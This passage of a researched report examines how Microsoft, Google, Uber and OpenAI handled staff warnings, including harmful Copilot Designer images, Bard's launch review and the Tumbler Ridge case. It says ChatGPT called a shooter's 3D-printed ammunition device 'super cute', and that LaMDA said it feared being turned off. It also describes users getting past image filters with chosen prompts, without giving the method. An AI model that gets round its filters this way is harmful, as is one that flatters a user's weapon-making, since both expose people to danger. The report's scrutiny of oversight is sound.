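| Disclose the known risks in the product | Microsoft's managers | Microsoft had not done so by 6 March 2024; no public sign of it since |
| Change the app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+" | Microsoft's managers | Microsoft had not done so by 6 March 2024; no public sign of it since |
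| Commission independent investigations of the legal department's demand and of the decision to keep marketing the tool without disclosing its risks | Microsoft's board | No public sign that the board did so |
| Commission an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports about AI | Microsoft's board | No public sign that the board did so |
| Help to educate the public, especially parents and teachers, about the risks | FTC | The FTC confirmed receiving the letter; no public sign of action |

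The two fallback requests would not have needed new engineering. They addressed the complaint that Microsoft advertised the tool for "Anyone. Anywhere. Any Device." while knowing that it could produce pictures unsuitable for children. In its press statements from early 2024, Microsoft did not explain why it turned them down.

### Whether anyone could reproduce his findings

In January, both companies said they had investigated Jones's report and that his technique did not get past their safety filters. In March, CNBC's reporters used the standard version of Copilot Designer to recreate almost every scenario he had described. *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, an opinion piece in Tom's Hardware by an editor who had tested such tools for about a year, reported similar results, including antisemitic caricatures.

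Both sets of findings can be correct, because Jones had made two separate claims. In December he reported a technique for bypassing the filters, which is the claim the companies denied. By March his main complaint was that the tool added sexual or violent content that users hadn't asked for, and CNBC's tests support this. Such pictures can get through without anyone bypassing the filters.

Outsiders cannot settle the December dispute because Jones's published letters do not describe the technique and the companies' statements do not describe their tests. Jones wrote on 14 December that the flaw was still open, so the companies may have fixed it before testing it or tested a slightly different technique.

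The March claim has better support, but nobody has published a failure rate. Jones supplied more than 200 bad images without saying how many he had generated in total. An image generator can produce a different picture from the same prompt each time, so a persistent tester will collect bad ones even from a tool that seldom fails. Microsoft could have calculated a rate from his anonymous ID or from its own records. For an app rated suitable for everyone, even a low failure rate would be a good argument for a warning or a higher age rating. The case for withdrawing the product depends much more on how high the rate is.

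Jones argued that both companies already knew of the problem. He cited the DALL-E 3 system card, an October 2023 report on the model's risks, in which OpenAI acknowledged that harmless prompts could occasionally produce suggestive pictures, particularly of women. The passage he quoted describes an early version of the model. It shows that the companies knew about the risk, but the evidence that the released product still had the problem comes from his tests and the reporters'.

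Mark Beccue, an analyst, told TechTarget that he was cautious because nobody else seemed to be complaining about Microsoft's tool, whereas many users had reported faults in Google's Gemini image generator. Google had just stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, a response that Jones held up to Microsoft's board as an example. But other people had complained about Microsoft's tool. An artist, Josh McDuffie, showed in late December that carefully chosen prompts could defeat its filters, and said he had been reporting this to Microsoft for weeks without a reply, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). McDuffie was deliberately trying to beat the filters, so his experience supports Jones's view that they were weak more than it supports Jones's claim about innocent prompts.

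### What changed in the product, and when

Microsoft tightened the tool at least twice in early 2024, first after the Swift images. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that Microsoft had added protections following the site's own coverage, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported this on 29 January. Jones wrote to the senators the next day, so his letter cannot have caused the change. His December reports might have helped Microsoft's engineers, but no document connects them to the change.

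Microsoft made the second change by 8 March, two days after CNBC published his story. Copilot Designer now refused several of the prompts in CNBC's report and requests for pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Stuff (2024) tried some of the prompts and met the same refusals. Neowin reported that a Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC the company was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments" to its filters, wording that presents the change as routine maintenance.

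The dates suggest that publicity led Microsoft to block the prompts. In an internal post on 14 February, Jones described disturbing images generated from prompts about abortion and images of armed teenagers, and noted that he had reported the second problem before. Three weeks later CNBC found that his prompts still worked, and Microsoft blocked them within two days of CNBC's report. The new blocks matched CNBC's examples too closely for routine maintenance to explain, though Microsoft's engineers may already have been preparing the change.

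The fix was also narrow. Blocking a phrase stops the tool from making the kind of pictures that reporters have just published, but it doesn't change what the model tends to draw. After 8 March the tool could still produce violent scenes of road accidents. Jones had given sexualised pictures of women at road accidents as a leading example in his letter to the FTC. The tool could also still show copyrighted cartoon characters in settings their owners would object to.

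### What the authorities and Microsoft did later

The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to comment further. It later investigated Microsoft, but *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) describes an inquiry into competition, and nothing links it to Jones. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, which removed one of the conflicts of interest he had complained about, but it reportedly did so to ease antitrust regulators' concerns (George Washington University, *Media Tip Sheet*, 2024).

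AIWI's *Shane Jones*, an undated case study, found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board had acted on any of Jones's requests. Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market in response to his warnings. The directors may have questioned managers in private, as board committees often do, but that would not be the independent investigation he asked for.

Jones kept his job. AIWI records that he was still a principal software engineering manager at Microsoft and still tested AI products in his spare time. Neither Jones nor the press has mentioned a dismissal, a demotion or a formal warning, although a poor appraisal or a missed promotion might never become public. The only documented action against him was the demand that he delete his letter, which limited what he could say but carried no known penalty. He told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower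 and would seek legal protection as one if he needed it.

His relations with OpenAI improved. The company met with him to discuss his concerns and later publicly thanked him for finding another way around DALL-E 3's safeguards.

### When one company sells another company's model

OpenAI chose the training data for DALL-E 3 and trained the model. Microsoft decided which prompts Copilot Designer would refuse, which pictures it would block, what age rating the app would carry and how to advertise it. A harmful picture reached a user only when both companies' precautions had failed, so each could truthfully say the other had a part in it.

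OpenAI and Microsoft each pointed to the other. In October 2023, Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* reported that users of the message board 4chan were making antisemitic propaganda with Microsoft's tool. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3". Less than four months later, Microsoft said it had sent Jones to OpenAI "since his report concerned an OpenAI product".

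In December Jones wanted OpenAI to withdraw the model, because he thought filters could not make it safe. By March he was asking Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer instead. He told the Associated Press reporter O'Brien that the "core issue" was still OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the faults he had found in Copilot Designer (*Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*). ChatGPT used the same model, so if he was right, better filters would have removed many of the harmful pictures, and Microsoft did not need OpenAI's permission to install them.

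The referral to OpenAI therefore made sense only for fixes that required retraining DALL-E 3, which only OpenAI could do. Microsoft alone could change Copilot Designer's filters, add a warning, raise the age rating or switch the product off.

Referring Jones to OpenAI also weakened his position. At Microsoft he had a manager, an incident system and a responsible-AI office to write to, but to OpenAI he was a member of the public filling in a web form. Yet when he wrote an open letter to OpenAI's directors, Microsoft's lawyers could still reach him through his manager. In the same week as his March letters, more than 150 researchers and other experts published a letter asking AI companies to indemnify people who test their models in good faith. An engineer in Jones's position would need that promise from the model's maker as well as protection from his own employer.

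Jones does not mention anyone offering to take his report to the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists "effective governance across the AI supply chain" among the company's priorities for the year ahead. When an employee reports a fault, a simple first step could be for the seller to keep the case open until the model's maker replies, and meanwhile to have someone check whether the seller's own filters could deal with the fault.

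Microsoft says one of its senior product leaders passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI, which "investigated the matter right away". Neither company gave a date. By 14 December, nobody had told Jones about any investigation, and he said he published his letter because OpenAI had not responded.

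## Objections in Google's research and launch reviews

Several of the people who objected to Google's AI had the job of examining it. They could put a warning into a paper or a risk assessment and expect a manager to read it, whereas Shane Jones tested Copilot Designer in his own time and had to find someone at Microsoft to take his findings. But Google's managers also decided whether the paper came out and whether the product launched.

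### Timnit Gebru's paper on language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. Google's search engine already relied on one. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft. Gebru and her co-authors warned that training such models used a lot of energy and money, and that there was too much training text to check for racist or sexist language. They also thought the models diverted effort from systems that might really understand language, and that fluent machine-written text could easily fool people.

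The warnings were fairly mild. The paper drew on published studies, and Mitchell thought it would come across as boring, according to a Wired article quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*.

Gebru and Google disagree about the internal review. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper on 7 October and that Google approved it the next day. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, later complained in an email to staff that the authors had given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks and had sent the paper to a conference without waiting for reviewers' comments. Gebru told colleagues in an email that she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before she started writing, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had waited two months for the policy staff's comments. Platformer published both emails in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher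 fired at Google*. Both accounts may be accurate, since authors can discuss a paper widely and still submit it for review late.

In November a senior manager called Gebru to a meeting with about two hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th. By her account, Google would not tell her who had objected, and her own manager could only read a confidential document of criticisms aloud to her. She wrote a detailed response and received another order to retract.

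Dean told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft that MIT Technology Review saw had 128 references and mentioned some work of this kind, but argued that such work had not gone far enough. Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. Missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, so Dean's explanation does not account well for an order to withdraw it. The reviewers may have had stronger objections, but Gebru was not allowed to read their comments and so could not answer them.

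### Whether she resigned

Gebru asked Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, for an explanation. Gebru said she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion of the paper and how Google had handled it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). In Dean's account, she demanded the exact feedback and the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and said she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date".

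She also wrote to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list, telling members to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody at Google was accountable for acting on them. She described the order to retract her paper as an example of how the company silenced people, and suggested that members consider outside pressure, such as from members of Congress.

The next day Google told her that it could not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation. It also told her that parts of her email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to tweets quoted by NDTV. The company cut off her work account while she was still on holiday. Dean told staff that she had decided to resign, but Gebru said he had fired her.

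Both sides agree that she raised the possibility of leaving, but she had offered to negotiate a date, and Google ended her employment at once, citing an email unrelated to that offer. "Fired" is therefore the better word, even if she would probably have left within months. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter within days. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*, they rejected the claim that she had resigned and called the email to the mailing list a pretext.

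### Mitchell's dismissal and the research review

Mitchell defended Gebru in an email to Google, calling the firing "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision", VentureBeat reported. Shortly afterwards Google began investigating Mitchell and locked her out of its systems for five weeks, then dismissed her on 19 February 2021. Google told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). The New York Times later described the offence as saving some work emails to a personal Google Drive account. The two descriptions could refer to the same files, and judging which is fairer would require a list of what she copied.

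On the day of her dismissal, Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's departure. He promised to grade executives on diversity and to double the human resources staff working on employee retention, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Google also announced changes to its research policies after an inquiry. It reorganised its responsible-AI work under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president, who pledged to double the AI ethics staff.

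In 2020 Google added a review for research papers on "sensitive topics" (The Verge Today, 2020). Researchers who wanted to test Google's own services for bias had to consult the legal, public relations and policy teams first. Other sensitive topics reportedly included China, the oil industry and religion. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, cited two employees who said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for those for Google Cloud. The report noted that research papers did need a review. A paper about a flaw in a product could therefore face a stricter check than the product's release.

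In January 2022 Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, publish a paper arguing mathematically that the largest models were especially vulnerable to attack and to leaks of private data. Reviewers asked for substantial changes. He declined to make them and released the paper through his university, the École Polytechnique, an option a full-time Google researcher would not have had. An executive presentation at Google later warned of similar privacy problems. El Mhamdi resigned in 2023, complaining of "research censorship".

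### The launch of Bard

In 2020 Google held back a chatbot called Meena because it judged the risk too great, according to three people quoted in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the New York Times' account. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that releasing AI was now the priority. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group that reviewed products, attended the meeting and described it to her staff. In a recording that the Times heard, she summed up Walker's message as "Let's get in line".

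In December Gennai explained to her group what this might mean for reviews, in which Google scored products on several measures before release. She said a product would still have to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

Before releasing its chatbot, Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

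In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted their risk evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its release. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. She replied that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

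The two versions are at least partly compatible. Gennai could have both lengthened the list of risks and removed the sentence advising against launch, and she did not deny removing it in the replies that newspapers published. It matters whether senior leaders knew about that sentence, because a list of risks alone would not have told them that the two people who had studied the product most closely thought it unready. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version that reached the leaders would settle most of this.

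Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates, which would make the limited release a concession to the objectors. But employees told Bloomberg that by December Google's leaders had already decided to call new products "experiments", hoping the public would forgive their faults. If so, Google chose the label about three months before the reviewers wrote their evaluation, and then used the label as a reason they could not recommend against launch.

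Some staff thought that Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. They may have been right, since the testers' worst examples do not show how often Bard went wrong. No report names the two reviewers or mentions any action against them. Several ethics employees told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The year before, Gennai had also helped to judge a concern raised by Blake Lemoine, an engineer who was testing chatbots built on LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, for hate speech and other harmful output. Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient. He transcribed nine conversations and submitted a written argument to Google, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*. In one conversation, the chatbot described itself as a person and said it was afraid of being turned off.

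Gennai and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, rejected Lemoine's claim. According to Fortune (2022), a spokesperson said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the evidence and told him it did not support his claim. In early June 2022 Google put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality, because he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of Congress. He also took his case to the Washington Post. Google fired him in July. In a statement quoted by Cyprus Mail (2022), Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently broken data security policies despite "lengthy engagement".

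Google gave Lemoine a hearing, whether or not he was right. Two senior people considered his evidence, and Google told him its conclusion, but it said little about how thorough their review was. Google told Engadget that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*), but did not say whether any of them had examined sentience. The only people known to have judged his evidence worked for Google, which owned the model. An outside expert on consciousness might have reached the same conclusion and been more persuasive.

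Lemoine was almost certainly wrong about what his transcripts showed. LaMDA had learned from human dialogue, in which people often talk about being persons and fearing death, so it could produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed the year before and who had no reason to defend the company, similarly wrote that such systems model how people express intentions without developing intentions of their own.

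A company can also ignore an employee who turns out to be right, and later events would not be enough to tell whether anyone had listened. Google gave Lemoine a better hearing than Gebru, although her warnings rested on far stronger evidence than his. By her account, she was not even told who had objected to her paper.

### Military work at Google DeepMind

Google's AI principles ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms from 2018 until February 2025, when the company removed those prohibitions. According to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*, about 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. They made up roughly 5% of the laboratory.

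One DeepMind engineer in the UK used internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's sale of cloud services to Israel's Ministry of Defence. The engineer also helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, to restore Google's old principles. HR staff then held meetings where, by the engineer's account, they discouraged any criticism of the change or mention of Google's connection to the war in Gaza. After more flyers and posters, Google dismissed the engineer in autumn 2025. The engineer then brought a claim in an English employment tribunal for unfair dismissal, belief discrimination and mistreatment of a whistleblower, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the engineer. Google told Computer Weekly (*Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*)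 that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions within its policies. There is no public ruling in the case.

In August 2025 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, raised the same subject with her immediate colleagues. She wrote to them about Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon had signed with Israel, and asked to discuss it at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori then posted news articles in internal channels, and that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. Her team worked on uses of AI such as saving electricity and had no power over the contract. Even if the team had discussed her objection, someone would still have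 had to take it to the executives who had that power.

In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), a DeepMind researcher at the time, describes sending memos to Google's lawyers and warning senior managers that the company would probably give in. They assured him that it would not. About 250 employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page document that proposed draft contract terms and a body to review military deals. The body would have included two Cloud staff among its seven members and could have delayed a deal by no more than ten days.

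On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred Turner to some of their staff, who liked the idea but told him he would not hear back for months. Turner pointed out that Google might sign a deal much sooner and asked the senior staff for a decision either way. They read the message and did not answer. Google signed a classified deal before the end of the month, and Turner left.

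Turner says there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about, and warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. But if his dates are right, the proposal reached someone with considerable authority and then stalled among the people Hassabis had asked to judge it. Even if they disagreed with all of it, they could have sent Hassabis a short assessment before the signing.

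More than 580 employees also asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse the deal. Google signed it a day later, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose". Its guardrails against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight are only advisory.

An internal review seems to have stopped one military project. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reports that Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". No public evidence connects the withdrawal to an employee's complaint.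 Reviewers could assess the contest's specific purpose, but they have much less to examine under the classified deal, because Google supplies a general model and may never learn what the Pentagon does with it.

Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, took sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned the same month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military work and that the company appeared to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviewed such contracts consistently, had "dedicated channels" for concerns and prohibited retaliation, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Dean left Google over the summer, but no public evidence links his departure to the deal.

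Other DeepMind staff in the UK asked Google in May to recognise two trade unions. After talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. A union official said managers had left the matter to HR as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Recognition through the committee would oblige Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but staff would still need Google's agreement to bargain over military contracts.

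## Staff warnings about harm to users and the public

Google's testers warned that Bard's diving advice could kill someone, and no public evidence shows whether it did. In other cases, a death or a lawsuit has made it possible to compare a warning with what happened next. The earliest of these involved Uber, which was testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2018.

### Robbie Miller's email at Uber

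On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed its head, Eric Meyhofer, and several other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents", that one was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that several backup drivers, who sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed, lacked proper vetting or training. One car had driven along a pavement, and another avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. He complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks. According to MyJoyOnline, he recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, halting tests after any accident and reviewing every incident immediately. Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* (2018) adds that he wanted two backup drivers in each car.

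Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The lone backup driver was looking down towards her phone, and a television show was streaming on her account. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the driver's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

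Miller had made much the same complaints. In autumn 2017, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. Its rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

The executives had time to act on the email. Uber stopped all its road tests on 19 March, the day after the crash, so it could have stopped them on the 14th. It is less certain that Miller's milder remedies would have saved Herzberg. A second person in the car might have noticed the phone or seen her in the road, though under the old arrangement that person was also busy making notes on a laptop.

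Miller resigned three days after sending the email. A colleague said that none of the recipients had answered him, while Uber told The Points Guy that his manager had replied and promised that the leadership would look into his claims. Both accounts can be true if the manager was not one of the recipients. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), Uber included his concerns in an internal safety review only after the crash. When testing resumed that December, Uber limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and to 25 mph, down from 45.

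### Reading a warning after the harm

People who know how something ended tend to think they would have seen it coming. This hindsight bias makes an old warning look clearer than it was, because readers fill in details the writer did not have. It also leads people to overlook warnings about harms that never happened. It is unfair to managers too, because an executive who weighed a risk sensibly and was unlucky can look just like one who never considered it.

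One way to guard against hindsight is to judge a warning by what a careful manager would have done on the day it arrived if nobody had been hurt later. Miller's email does well on this test. It reported test cars driving on pavements, which needs attention whether or not anyone has been killed. He gave a rate of damage, described incidents that his superiors could look up, and asked for specific measures.

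Another protection is to count the equally alarming warnings that turned out to be wrong. This matters a great deal when staff are predicting what a stranger will do, but less in Miller's case, because he was mostly reporting accidents that had already happened.

### The ChatGPT account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Standard's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

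On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting. Once her name was public, it discovered that she had used a second account.

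#### The threshold

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that, from what OpenAI could see in June 2025, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She said the company had since made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who pose a risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that under the old rule, a user who gave none of those details was unlikely to qualify for referral, even if reviewers were very worried.

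The employees and the leaders may therefore have agreed about what the messages contained. The employees seem to have been asking whether this person was dangerous, and the leaders whether the case met the company's standard. If so, more evidence of the same kind would not have changed the leaders' decision. Someone would have had to argue that the standard was wrong, which is hard to do during an urgent case.

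There are serious reasons for a strict standard for referring users to the police. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many of them write violent fiction, vent their anger or confide dark thoughts. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers referred 1,000 accounts a year and two of those users later attacked someone. The reviewers would have been right to worry about those two, but the police would also have looked into 998 people who were never going to hurt anybody. That may be justified if a referral means an officer checks a file and makes a phone call. It is much harder to justify if armed police arrive at the home of a teenager in a mental health crisis. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that AI companies should be more open about their safety rules rather than report more of their users.

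The employees had identified a single account and wanted OpenAI to take a single action, which would have required little of the company, but they apparently could not say whom the user would attack, or when. The RCMP might have been able to add relevant information. According to Israel National News, local police already knew Van Rootselaar, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's staff had no way of knowing this. An ambiguous warning can therefore still be worth passing on, since the recipient may have information that the sender lacks.

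Calling the police might not have prevented the shooting. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and officers who had already visited the home might have done nothing more. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had had the opportunity to prevent the killings, according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026). OpenAI had an opportunity to give the police another chance to intervene, which is a smaller but still serious claim.

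#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026, 16 days after the shooting, that OpenAI had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts about its criteria "several months ago". She added that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under the new rules if it found the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated monitoring should be.

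If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting, it had decided without hindsight that the old threshold was too strict, which supports the employees who wanted to call the police. In that case, it could also have rechecked accounts it had already banned, including Van Rootselaar's, before the attack. If it relaxed them afterwards, the change shows only that it was reacting to the shooting. O'Leary's wording suggests the earlier date, but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect.

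Solomon later said that OpenAI would review earlier flagged cases under the new standards and report any that qualified to the RCMP. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Such a review could help correct for hindsight. It would show how many accounts had looked as alarming as this one, and the police could find out how many of those users went on to harm anybody.

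#### Who overruled the staff

Families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

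The September plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department reported to him, and that public relations had played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he did not deny that the investigators had recommended a referral, and he did not name the person who turned it down.

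The lawsuits could show whether the investigators themselves called the threat credible, which matters because OpenAI's explanation depends on its not having found credible and imminent planning. They could also show whether whoever made the final decision knew more about assessing threats than the investigators did. A written recommendation from June 2025, with the reply, would do much to settle both questions. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the deeper problem was that "the only people looking at safety systems" also make money from the product.

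Altman apologised in April, in a letter to the town's newspaper, for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province filed its own lawsuit in California in September, and that its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

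On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

The reviewers in June 2025 can fairly be judged only on the messages they saw before the ban, and hindsight could distort that judgment for anyone who reads the logs. Mother Jones reported in November that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer "super cute", and it is hard to read that now and imagine not calling the police. Any messages from the second account are relevant to a different failure, which is that OpenAI did not notice a banned user had come back.

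### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed the plan. She had raised concerns that it would damage users' well-being and children's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026).

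OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence, saying she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, who had accused her of it. She told the Wall Street Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. TechSpot reported that OpenAI denied the dismissal was related to issues she had raised.

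Press accounts describe what Beiermeister objected to but quote no memo or email, so it is hard to tell how specific her objections were. A warning that erotica will harm users' well-being is broad, and reasonable people can disagree about what adults should be free to do with a chatbot. Altman defended the feature as part of treating adults like adults. A warning about children is easier to test. OpenAI planned to restrict the mode to verified adults, so it could measure how often its age check let minors through and delay the launch until that rate fell below an agreed limit. If Beiermeister asked for something like that, her managers had a clear request to accept or refuse, but if she argued only that the company should not offer erotica at all, the disagreement was over policy.

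OpenAI had not released the mode when her dismissal became public in February 2026, and Altman was defending the plan. There was no outcome to compare with her warning, so there was less risk of hindsight bias. But people who think OpenAI treated her unfairly may assume she was right about the feature, and people who believe the discrimination accusation may dismiss her concerns. Neither conclusion follows, because the accusation has no bearing on whether an age check works.

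### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

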